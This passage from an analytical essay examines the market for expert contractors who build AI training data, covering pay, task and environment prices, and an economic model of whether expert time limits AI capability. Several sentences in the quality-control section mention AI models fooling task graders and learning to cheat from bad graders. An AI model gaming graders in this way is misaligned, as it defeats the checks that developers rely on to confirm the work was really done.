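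The bankers belonged to OpenAI's Project Mercury. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) describes the project from internal documents and an unnamed source. OpenAI had more than 100 of them, including former employees of JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, along with some current MBA students. They wrote prompts and built Excel financial models for deals such as restructurings and stock market listings, and they had to follow Wall Street conventions down to margin widths and italicized percentages. Each person was expected to submit one model a week. A reviewer sent back comments, and the banker fixed the problems before the work went into OpenAI's systems.

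Applicants for Project Mercury had almost no contact with people. A chatbot interviewed them for about 20 minutes, and then they took a test on financial statements and another on modeling. OpenAI says that outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay its experts.

Bankers had good reason to sign up for Project Mercury. Analysts on live deals often work more than 80 hours a week. At that pace, an analyst earning $200,000 a year would make about $50 an hour, a third of what Project Mercury paid, and couldn't choose the hours.

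### What contractors actually earn

An hourly rate is a poor guide to income because the hours are seldom steady. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay by a television writer, describes a project that was supposed to last two months at 20 hours a week. It supplied 10 hours a week for two weeks and then disappeared one morning without notice, leaving the writer with 20 hours of work out of the roughly 170 expected.

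Some of the time is also unpaid. What a contractor really makes per hour is

effective pay = advertised rate × paid hours ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

In the Communications Workers of America survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week. At $15 an hour, adding eight unpaid hours would lower effective pay to $11.76. Most of these workers were not experts, and a union that wants to organize them helped run the survey, but experts also report unpaid time. Breaking Even This Week, a newsletter for gig workers, relays reports of 40 hours of unpaid onboarding at Outlier, Scale AI's platform. Someone who then got 100 hours of work at $50 an hour would have averaged about $36 an hour overall.

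Mercor tracked its workers' time with monitoring software. Dzieza's interviewees who ran over the target time for a task feared removal from the project, so some switched the software off and finished unpaid. Nearly everyone he spoke to said that targets got tighter and pay got lower as projects went on, though he also met a playwright making $10,000 a month.

Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that by July 2026 Mercor was, by its own figures, paying more than 30,000 contractors over $4 million a day. That is $28 million a week, or about $930 per contractor, which would come to around $48,000 over a full year if the work lasted that long. At $110 an hour, the average contractor works roughly eight and a half hours a week. The true number of hours is higher if $110 is an average of advertised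 rates, because much of the lower-paid work is offered in large volumes.

The labs cause much of the stopping and starting. People in the industry told Dzieza that a developer typically finds its model weak in, say, chemistry, orders a batch of data from chemists, then pauses the project to see whether the data helped. It may come back for more, or want only organic chemists, or move on to biology. Vendors keep many chemists available in the meantime, which costs them almost nothing because the chemists are independent contractors.

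### What the lab pays

Mercor pays its experts about two thirds of what its customers pay, so an expert who earns $110 an hour costs a lab about $165. On the same split, an attorney who earns $400 an hour costs about $600, and Project Mercury's bankers would have cost OpenAI about $225 an hour, though its suppliers may have taken a different cut.

The contractors' share is shrinking, as Mercor's rising gross margin shows, even though the company has grown enormously: The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that its gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% more than in all of 2025, which puts the 2025 total at about $361 million. A company that needed so many more experts, and had trouble getting them, would probably have had to give them a bigger share. (Part of the change may come from selling simulated software and other products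 that use less contractor time.)

Labs increasingly buy finished tasks, and the best public source for their prices is a set of interviews that Barber and Denain conducted around the start of 2026. They interviewed 18 people, nine by phone or video and nine in writing, who worked at startups that build RL environments, at established labs, and at "neolabs" (newer, smaller AI developers). Four more people only checked the findings. All were anonymous and none were chosen at random, so the interviews are better evidence of the usual range of prices than of an average. Sellers and buyers gave similar answers, which makes the reported range more credible.

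Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though in rare cases a very complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. The environment is a separate expense. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Barber and Denain. One interviewee had heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack. Two founders independently said that exclusive use costs four to five times as much.

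The table below uses these prices to estimate the cost of 10,000 tasks. A simulated application can support hundreds of tasks, so the estimate assumes that the lab needs 50 environments with 200 tasks each. The middle column assumes that each task costs $1,000 and that 40 of the environments are simple and 10 are complicated.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tasks | $2 million | $10 million | $20 million |
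| 50 environments | $1 million | $3.8 million | $15 million |
| Total | $3 million | $13.8 million | $35 million |
| Total with exclusive use (4.5 times as much) | $13.5 million | $62 million | $158 million |

The last row may be too high because it treats all the quoted prices as non-exclusive, and Barber and Denain don't say whether they are. Coding tasks would be cheaper on the second row because each usually gets its own small environment that costs little to set up. Ten thousand of the rare $20,000 tasks would cost $200 million, not counting environments.

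For a big lab these are modest sums. The middle total is less than a tenth of 1% of the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2026. The work also doesn't require many experts. If two thirds of the $1,000 price of a task goes to experts earning $110 an hour, it pays for about six hours of their time, and 10,000 tasks need about 61,000 hours. Thirty people working full time could do that in a year. Mercor's contractors together work about four times that total every week.

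### Does anything point to a shortage?

Far fewer experts are working than have signed up. Mercor claims more than five million experts in its network, and about 30,000 of them, or 0.6%, work in a given week. Vendors have an incentive to overstate the size of their networks, but even if only one in 20 of Mercor's experts were qualified and willing, there would be about eight candidates for each person working. One of Dzieza's interviewees had applied for dozens of Mercor jobs and gotten three, which he says is not unusual.

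Measured in full-time jobs, the workforce is even smaller. At $110 an hour, $28 million a week buys about 255,000 hours, the equivalent of 6,400 people working 40 hours each. Other vendors would add to that, perhaps several times over. But the United States alone has more than a million lawyers and about a million doctors, and vendors recruit worldwide and in dozens of other occupations.

The best evidence on pay would be rates for the same work in the same field at several dates, but very little of that is public. Where earlier and later rates are available, pay mostly fell. The video taggers' pay fell 24%. Breaking Even This Week reports that effective pay on Outlier dropped from about $50 an hour to about $20. Those cuts affected generalists most, and Scale closed a team of generalist contractors in Dallas in October 2025 to concentrate on expert work.

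There is less pay data for specialists. Project Mercury paid $150 an hour in October 2025. A year later, Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) described rates "reaching $150 an hour and beyond," and in November 2026 Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, gave $100 an hour or more as the going rate for professionals. These rates don't look like a bidding war, although a rise in one specialty could easily go unnoticed. The $400 rate for attorneys isn't by itself evidence of a shortage, because a lawyer who can bill a client $400 an hour won't train a chatbot for $50, however many other lawyers there are.

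Average pay can also mislead, because it rises when vendors replace video taggers with physicists, even if nobody's rate has changed. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, and a shift toward experts would raise average pay on any platform.

Good experts could be scarce even if their pay doesn't reflect it. Only about half a dozen AI companies buy such data in bulk, which gives them the power to hold pay down even when they want more people. Contractors also sign strict non-disclosure agreements, so they can't show a new employer what they did or for whom, and a chemist who writes superb tasks can't easily charge more than one who writes mediocre ones. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that this secrecy gives the labs pricing power. But such a shortage should still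 leave projects unfilled, and the contractors' complaints are nearly all about too little work.

### Why managing experts is harder than finding them

Sellers of expert data told Barber and Denain the same thing. "Finding the experts isn't that hard," one founder said; the hard part was managing them and controlling the quality of their work. Another founder said the only thing limiting the company's revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks at the quality customers required. Founders have an interest in this view, since they sell careful work. But a researcher at a neolab, which buys such work, also said that people who can oversee task building are hard to find.

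Reviewers also have to catch cheating by the experts. A lab that pays a doctor for an example answer wants knowledge the model lacks. If the doctor pastes in a chatbot's answer, the lab has paid $165 an hour for an answer it could have generated for pennies. The retail specialist in Dzieza's feature, whose job was to stump the models, asked Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request they couldn't answer. She then had a different chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI and make it sound more human. A reviewer would have trouble spotting that, and the request may even have been good.

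She did this after her target time per task had dropped from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. So vendors cause part of their own quality problem. With plenty of applicants waiting, they are tempted to cut the time per task, but rushed workers cut corners, and someone has to check their work more closely. At Mercor, the checker was often a recent graduate. Contractors with long careers complained to Dzieza about managers in their twenties who gave contradictory instructions, and one contractor asked for guidance and got a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes.

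Honest experts also write tasks whose graders a model can fool. In each round of closing loopholes, someone has to review high-scoring attempts and judge whether the model really did the work. That person needs to know both the profession and how models cheat. To show that a very hard task is possible, a second expert has to solve it without seeing the answer.

That check would cost $6.6 million for all 10,000 tasks if each blind solution takes four hours at $165 an hour. This is about two thirds of the $10 million that the tasks themselves cost at $1,000 each. If 1,000 of the tasks were broken, skipping the check would waste $2.4 million of compute, based on Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task. On those numbers alone, it would make financial sense to check only a sample, but a task with a bad grader can also teach the model to cheat, which is worse than wasting compute.

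Interviewees thought the best task makers included people who had made benchmarks that others actually use, and people who spend all day with AI coding tools and have a feel for what the models can't do yet. These skills are rarer than a law degree because hardly anyone needed them five years ago, so the shortage will probably ease as more people gain experience. Haste also lowers the quality of the environments. One researcher complained of buggy website copies, thrown together with AI, that were useless for training.

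Revenue growth doesn't show how tight this constraint is. Mercor evidently found enough managers to deliver some work, but only its customers know whether the average task got better or worse.

### What could shrink the supply

Lawsuits are the most direct threat to the way vendors work. In the six months before Dzieza's feature appeared in early 2026, contractors filed three class actions against Mercor, and others had earlier sued Surge and Scale. The plaintiffs argue that the companies control their work so closely that they are employees, not independent contractors. In the United States, employees can be entitled to overtime, unemployment insurance and the minimum wage. Mercor cut pay on the video project to $16, which was below the minimum wage in California and several other states. A supervisor wrote that the company wouldn't actively recruit in those states but people already on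 the project could stay.

If the contractors won and employee status added 25% to labor costs, the $110 expert would cost $137.50. If Mercor still kept $55, the lab's bill would rise from $165 to about $193 an hour, which a lab could afford. Having to pay people while they wait for work would hurt vendors more, because their business depends on a large reserve of idle contractors. They might respond by keeping fewer people on call or hiring abroad. Legal trouble can also put a company out of business. Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama, an annotation firm not known for expert work, began to liquidate in November 2026 and blamed lawsuits.

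Some experts refuse to train AI that may replace them. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist, trained models in Portuguese and creative writing for Mercor. The model absorbed her corrections within about a week, making them unnecessary, according to the publication Human Resources Director, and she came to feel that she was making "more of a monster." She now works in sales. Most people with such doubts seem to keep working. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 36% believed they were training AI to do their own jobs but were still doing the work. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a car journalist who was laid off in 2024 and now critiques AI-written news articles, explained to The Wall Street Journal that his stopping wouldn't stop AI, according to Futurism.

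Confidentiality limits what experts can share more than it limits how many experts are available. Mercor's chief executive has said that banks such as Goldman Sachs don't want to give labs the data to automate their business, so labs turn to people who used to work there. A former banker can show how to value a company but can't share the files from a real merger, and lawyers and doctors have duties of confidentiality to clients and patients. This is presumably one reason vendors have teams invent whole companies' worth of documents. That work takes many expert hours, even though better versions of the material already exist in firms' private files.

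A security breach at Mercor in March 2026 tested how readily experts would leave. According to Breaking Even This Week, it exposed source code, personal information and video interviews, and affected more than 40,000 people. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility. In a proposed class action, *Gill v. Mercor.io*, contractors accuse the company of neglecting basic precautions such as encryption and multi-factor authentication. Meta stopped working with Mercor, but most of the experts appear, from the outside, to have stayed. In July the company was still paying more than 30,000 people.

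### What enlarges it

Many stayed because they had few alternatives. Bianet describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, writers without enough work, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find jobs, as well as people with full-time jobs who do this work in the evenings. On Handshake's job site, postings in August 2025 were down more than 16% from a year earlier, and applications per posting were up 26%. By then, Handshake was recruiting the same job seekers to train AI.

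A stronger job market would presumably draw some of these people away, and vendors would have to pay more to keep them. But AI may also be adding to the supply. Dzieza interviewed a television writer whose show had begun using ChatGPT to draft episodes, and who then took a job writing a science fiction screenplay for an AI company. An illustrator in her fifties had lost 85% of her work, which she blamed on AI, before she signed up with Mercor. If models take over more professional work, more professionals will be available to train them, at least in fields where the models can still improve.

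Full-time jobs can attract experts who would never do gig work. LawFuel's *Harvey Comes Calling As BigLaw Associates Trade the Billable Hour* (2026) reports that AI companies hired 46 lawyers from the 200 largest American law firms in the first half of 2026, with the legal software company Harvey hiring the most. That is very few lawyers, and not all of them do expert data work. Law360's *BigLaw Talent Flows To AI Firms, Often Beyond Legal* notes that lawyers who go to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI often do something other than law.

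Mercor's chief executive told Advisor Perspectives that he wants to expand the contractor base "by many orders of magnitude." Three orders of magnitude would take it from 30,000 people to 30 million, and the present surplus doesn't show whether supply would be sufficient at that scale.

Shortages are more plausible today in narrow specialties. Recent Mercor postings have sought a physicist who works on general relativity, a physician with experience of primary care in Rwanda, and a voice actor who can play a customer service agent in fluent Hebrew. An hour of these experts' time can also produce less than it used to. A linguist Dzieza interviewed once submitted three or four rubrics a week, each built on a request that the model failed. By late 2025 the model could find the right papers on almost any obscure theory or Indigenous language he tried, so he was lucky to finish one rubric a week.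 If his hours and hourly rate stayed the same, each rubric cost three or four times as much as before.

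## What would have to be true for expert time to limit capability?

Expert time is a bottleneck in a useful sense only if, when compute keeps growing and expert input doesn't keep up, each further increase in compute achieves less, and eventually almost nothing. Rising prices and unmet demand are not enough to establish this. A rubric that costs four times as much as it used to is still a small expense for a company that spends billions on compute, and labs may want more expert time than they have, but they also want more of every other input. A little mathematics shows what such a bottleneck would imply for budgets and prices.

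### A formula with two inputs

Economists describe how inputs combine by means of a production function, which turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common one is the constant-elasticity form:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)H^r]^(1/r)

Here K is compute, H is expert input and Y is capability, and all three start at 1. The weight a sets how much compute matters at that starting point, and r sets how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If expert time becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that wants the most capability for its money will use about 2% more compute per expert hour when the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is 0.5, it will use only about 0.5% more, because compute is a poor replacement for expert work.

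Capability has no natural unit, so the scale for Y is a modelling choice. In this formula, doubling both inputs doubles Y, so a Y of 7 means "as good as having seven times as much of both." A different scale would change the size of the gains but not the elasticity, because the same mixes of compute and expert time would still be equally good.

The weight a can be estimated from a lab's budget. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a lab buys its inputs in the cheapest combination, an input's cost share equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more of it. This is because the last dollar spent on each input must bring the same gain, or the lab would shift spending to the input that brought more. If expert input makes up 5% of costs, the low end of the most likely range for a large lab, then 1% more of it raises output by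 0.05%. In that case a is 0.95, if everything else in the budget counts as compute.

Now suppose compute rises tenfold while expert input stays at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and

Y = 1 / (0.95/10 + 0.05) = 6.9

More compute shrinks the first term in the brackets but can't touch the second, so Y can never pass 1/0.05, or 20. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^0.95 × H^0.05.)

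| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the compute | Output with 100 times the compute | Ceiling | Gain from 1% more expert input, at 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 | 0.34% |
| 0.7 | 8.3 | 53 | about 1,100 | 0.12% |
| 0.83 | 8.7 | 69 | 3.2 million | 0.08% |
| 1 | 8.9 | 79 | none | 0.05% |
| 2 | 9.3 | 91 | none | 0.016% |

All five rows start from the same 5% cost share, but the last column changes differently in each as compute grows. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain from 1% more expert input rises from 0.05% to 0.34%, and a sensible lab would want to spend about a third of its budget on experts. With an elasticity of 2, the gain falls and the expert share becomes negligible. A small share today therefore doesn't rule out a limit later, and the sign to look for is a share that rises as compute grows.

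An elasticity below one always produces a ceiling, but the ceiling can be too high to matter. The 0.7 figure is an estimate for capital and labor in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI using it as a reference point because there is no good estimate for AI research. At 0.7, labs could increase compute a hundredfold and still reach only a twentieth of the ceiling.

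Cunningham and colleagues find that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. If Y behaves like training compute, the lowest ceiling, 20, is about 19 points above the starting level. That is slightly more than the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. After that much progress, extra chips would stop helping unless labs improved their algorithms.

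### Three conditions, and how they can fail

For expert time to become a limit of this kind, three things have to hold:

- The elasticity of substitution between compute and expert input is below one.
- Expert input can't grow as fast as compute.
- Help from AI doesn't raise what an hour of expert time produces.

The elasticity could be above one if labs can use extra compute in place of extra expert work. The simplest way is to train on the same tasks again. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that when tasks are scarce, a model's performance depends mainly on the total amount of training, not on the number of distinct tasks. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites a result for math problems and fairly small models in which up to about 25 passes over the same tasks worked nearly as well as training on new ones. Presumably a model eventually learns all it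 can from a task, and repeating it stops helping. So compute may replace new tasks easily at first and then hardly at all, whereas the formula assumes a constant elasticity. Models can also write tasks and grade attempts, which would make compute a more lasting substitute for experts.

Expert input will have trouble growing as fast as compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. Mercor's contractors work about as many hours as 6,400 full-time employees. To keep pace with compute, they would have to work as many hours as 2.5 million full-time employees within five years.

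But expert input can grow much more slowly than compute without holding capability back much. Suppose expert input only doubles each year. After five years it has grown 32-fold, which for Mercor would mean about 205,000 full-time experts, while compute has grown 391-fold. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, capability rises about 250-fold, compared with 19-fold if expert input hadn't grown at all. In the very long run capability can grow no faster than the slower input, but five years of doubling looks feasible, given how many people have signed up for this work and are still waiting for it. Compute growth may also slow.

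AI developers might also get some of the knowledge without hiring experts. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data accumulates as a by-product of ordinary work, and data from one task can help with another. The supply of data would then grow with the use of AI instead of with a vendor's recruiting. But even where the model economy ends up fully automated, the share of tasks that people still do shrinks slowly in the long run.

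AI could raise or lower an expert's productivity. If a physician with a good model can write twice as many usable tasks per hour, the effect is the same as doubling the number of physicians. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, that raises the ceiling from 20 to 40 and the output from ten times the compute from 6.9 to 8.3.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that gains like this will continue. AI systems can draft demonstrations, tests, rubrics and RL environments while people still contribute what they know, and setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Better learning algorithms would also let models learn more from each example. But Forethought thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research itself, because labs have plenty of code to train on but little data that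 shows good judgment about which experiments to run. The paper argues for what is likely and does not measure how fast an expert's output is rising.

Even a low elasticity doesn't guarantee a lasting limit, because AI could also take over some of the experts' tasks completely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity below one, and lets the share that only people can do shrink as AI improves. If the experts' weight in the example above similarly fell from 5% to 1%, the ceiling would rise from 20 to 100.

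But better models also make the experts' job harder. If every expert's output per hour fell to a third, roughly as it did for the linguist who writes rubrics, ten times the compute would raise capability only 4.1-fold, and the ceiling would drop to 6.7. Experts' output per hour will rise over time only if AI tools speed up the writing faster than the models outgrow the tasks.

### Why budgets can't reveal the elasticity

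A lab's spending accounts aren't enough to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and expert time, because different price changes can produce the same accounts. Suppose a lab triples its spending on both, so that the experts' share stays at 5%. If the price of compute halved in the meantime and experts' pay didn't change, the lab now has six times as much compute and three times as many expert hours, and the constant share points to an elasticity of one. But if neither price changed, the lab bought three times as much of each, which it would have done whatever the elasticity.

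Prices are therefore essential. For a lab that minimizes its costs, the formula implies

expert spending ÷ compute spending = c × (price of expert time ÷ price of compute)^(1 − elasticity)

where c is a constant. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to experts, a 5% share rises to about 14% with an elasticity of 0.5 and falls to about 0.5% with an elasticity of 2.

Even with good price data, a rising share of spending on experts would be hard to interpret, because c isn't constant. When labs began to train heavily with RL, they needed tasks that nobody had written yet, and they would have spent more on experts at almost any elasticity. An analyst who saw only the rising share might conclude that compute was running into a limit. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking compute's share of research spending, on the grounds that it should rise as AI takes over work from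 people. That measure is ambiguous too, since a change in chip prices can also move the share.

If the labs' buying power holds down experts' pay, the experts' share of costs understates how much capability depends on them. Still, a severe shortage would be hard to miss. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a fixed supply of experts, a tenfold increase in compute would make an expert hour 100 times as valuable relative to a unit of compute. Specialists' pay has moved only modestly, which doesn't look like the early stages of such a rise.

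The closest thing to a measurement concerns the labs' own employees. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected wages, headcounts and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. From how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make compute a very good substitute for researchers.

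Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of large experiments it could support, because researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the latest ones, and those models keep growing. They divided research compute by the compute needed to train the lab's current models. With this measure, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and large experiments can't replace each other at all. Large experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, even though the price of a calculation had fallen steeply relative to wages.

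The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the true ratio was constant, getting it wrong doesn't bias the elasticity estimates, but if it changed over time, both could be off.

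An estimate for data contractors would have the same problem with units. Expert input is growing fast when measured in hours, but more slowly when measured in tasks that are hard for the newest model, because each of those tasks takes longer to write. Counting hours would make experts look easier to replace than counting tasks would.

Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what labs spend on data, let alone of how easily compute replaces it. For researchers and compute, they suggest experiments that give teams random amounts of each, or a cheaper survey that asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. A similar survey could cover expert data. If managers thought that doubling compute alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both compute and expert data, expert time would not be limiting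 progress much at present.

### Models that assume the answer

Some published models do treat data as a separate input to AI progress, but they tend to build in the answer. In Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, for example, compute and data combine in a constant-elasticity formula with an elasticity of about 0.83. They chose that value to match the form of scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's error from the resources that went into training it. The version they use is

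error = E + A/C^φ + B/D^φ

where C is compute, D is data, and E is the error that no amount of either can remove. If data is fixed, unlimited compute can shrink only the middle term, so the error never falls below E + B/D^φ.

Raising the error above E to the power −1/φ turns this into the constant-elasticity production function, with r = −φ and an elasticity of 1/(1 + φ). The elasticity is below one for any positive φ, and is 0.83 when φ is 0.2. The complementarity therefore follows from the choice to add two separate terms and does not depend on any evidence from labs.

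In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) also remark that computer scientists seem to assume, without saying so, that the main inputs to an AI model are complements. They fitted the same type of formula to 4,000 results from an image classifier trained with different amounts of data, training steps and model sizes. The formula was very good at predicting results they had held back, so it is at least a reasonable description of that system within the range they tried. They didn't count labor as an input to the model's quality, but one of their examples is a system that learns from X-rays paired with diagnoses, and somebody has to make the diagnoses. In their framework, that work would be part of the price of data.

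Most scaling laws for language models measure data as tokens of ordinary text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that the standard version also assumes the model sees each token only once, although in practice developers often repeat their data. A shortage of fresh text would constrain pre-training, but it would be weak evidence about whether a lab needs more experts, such as lawyers. Cunningham and colleagues include data as a possible bottleneck in their own model but leave open how strong it is. They add that post-training data may be easier to expand than other kinds, and that AI systems could help design future RL environments.

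### Mechanize's case for expensive tasks

The most concrete argument that compute and expert work need each other comes from Mechanize, the company that builds RL environments. In Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, the starting point is the cost of the attempts a model makes at each task. They assume that an attempt takes 500,000 tokens, that the lab could have sold those tokens for $15 per million (the price of xAI's model Grok 4), and that the model makes 64 attempts:

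500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480

If the lab uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400 at the attempt length Erdil and colleagues forecast. They estimated that a typical attempt in August 2025 used 100,000 tokens, which makes the total $480, and expected attempts to become five times longer within a year.

With that much compute at stake, a poor task can waste more money than its low price saves. Suppose half of all $100 tasks turn out to be useless, but only a tenth of $1,000 tasks do (these rates are invented). Including compute, each useful task costs the lab $5,000 if it buys the cheap ones and about $3,800 if it buys the expensive ones. If compute were free, the cheap ones would cost less, at $200 per useful task against about $1,100.

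The result depends heavily on the price of compute. xAI's price to customers includes a markup, and a lab gives up that revenue only if it has customers waiting for the capacity. If compute costs the lab a third as much, or $800 per task, the cheap tasks have a slightly lower total cost, at $1,800 against $2,000. A lab can also drop a task after the first run if every attempt fails, which limits the waste to $480 at the original price. It can't so easily spot a task whose grader rewards the wrong thing, which is probably the best reason to pay for quality.

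Erdil and colleagues predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard a few months later were lower, though the year wasn't over.

Even if the arithmetic is right, it shows only that good tasks are worth more to a lab with more compute. That is true at every elasticity in the table above, so it doesn't establish a limit. When compute rises tenfold and expert input stays fixed, an extra hour of expert time becomes 48 times as valuable with an elasticity of 0.5, but it also becomes three times as valuable with an elasticity of 2, where there is no ceiling. Erdil and colleagues expect spending on tasks and on compute to rise in proportion, which would keep the experts' share of costs constant. If the limit were tightening, that share should rise.

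Mechanize's founders had made a bolder claim a month earlier in *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025), writing that experts' tacit knowledge, skills and experience are "now the bottleneck to further AI progress." Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but have trouble writing down. They argue that teaching a model an infrastructure engineer's whole job takes specialists working full time for months on realistic environments, because a simple test can't check whether a system will stay up when part of it fails. Mechanize sells such environments, and both essays end by advertising jobs at the company.

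Besiroglu and colleagues give the historical example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind. It used more training compute than GPT-3 but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays and code. The two systems differed mainly in what they learned from. This is a good argument that data matters, but GPT-3 learned from text that its developer hadn't paid experts to write. In the same essay, Besiroglu and colleagues say that good RL environments are the bottleneck, and they advertise for software engineers. If labs are short of well-built environments, the scarce skill may be engineering or quality control, and hiring more doctors and lawyers wouldn't fix the shortage.

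If labs have been using RL compute on bad tasks, their models should improve sharply once they get good ones. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* reports hearing this argument in reply to doubts that more RL on software engineering would push progress well above its trend, and the title suggests skepticism. The prediction is hard to disprove if the improvement can always be postponed until after the next purchase of tasks. A lab could test it by training copies of one model on cheap and expensive task sets at several levels of compute. If expert work is the limit, the copies trained on cheap tasks should stop improving early, and the gap should widen as compute increases.

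## How much of recent AI progress came from expert data?

Better data probably accounts for a large part of AI progress since 2019, but it is much less clear how much paid experts have contributed. The best-measured improvement in data is better filtering of web text, which takes hardly any paid experts. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, have debated the experts' contribution at length in public. Patel thinks expert data underlies most of today's progress, while Greenblatt thinks labs could spend far less on experts without slowing down much.

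### Patel's case

Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, doubts that sample efficiency has improved much in the last few years. Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If models don't learn more from each example, they must have improved because developers gave them more and better examples, and used the compute needed to produce them.

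On this view, RL also produces data, because it turns compute into successful attempts that a model can learn from. But a model learns nothing from a task it always fails, so it must first be able to succeed occasionally. Patel thinks getting it to that point takes enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field, with at least hundreds of experts for each skill. He cites job listings at Mercor and Surge for people to turn old files into polished Word documents and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings.

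A figure of hundreds of experts is about right for the few projects whose size is public. HealthBench had 262 physicians and Project Mercury more than 100 bankers. But each of those projects covered much of a profession, not a single skill such as formatting a document. The listings also show only what labs buy, not how much worse the models would be without it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), a critical commentary, says Patel's view rests on the belief that AI learns a task only from examples of that task. If models pick up skills that nobody demonstrated, labs need fewer experts.

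Others had already argued that data deserves more credit. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, wrote that few new training methods of the past three years had a massive effect, and that the main exception, RL with automatic checks, depends heavily on its datasets. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) accepts much of this argument, partly because models had kept improving for a year without much growth in training compute. But both essays count filtered web pages and synthetic data as data progress, so they support Patel on data in general more than on experts.

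### What the lag of open models shows

Patel cites as further evidence how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up with the best closed ones. A rival can send a closed model millions of questions through its public interface and train on the answers, which is a form of distillation, but this doesn't reveal the model's architecture or training settings. Patel argues that if those mattered most, rivals would take longer to catch up.

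He uses a lag of four months, which Epoch AI measured in May 2026 on its Capabilities Index. The lag had grown slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). More recently, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind on December 3. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Some measurements give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were behind by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The most likely reason is that some developers train toward the public tests, though faulty hosting of open models may also lower their private scores. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of 4 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier,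 analysis finds* (2026). Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of 6 to 18 months. Four months is a fair figure for general benchmarks, but it probably understates the lag in real work.

Even the longer lags are surprisingly short for labs with so little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Suppose better software (methods and data together) cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, and the leaders' compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI computing capacity does. The combined gain is about tenfold a year, so a lab with the leaders' software and a tenth of their compute would be a year behind. If software instead improves tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, the lab would be eight months behind.

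Many followers are closer than that, so something must be making up for their lack of chips. Training on answers from the leaders' models is a natural explanation, and Epoch AI considers it the most compelling one. Patel is probably right to that extent.

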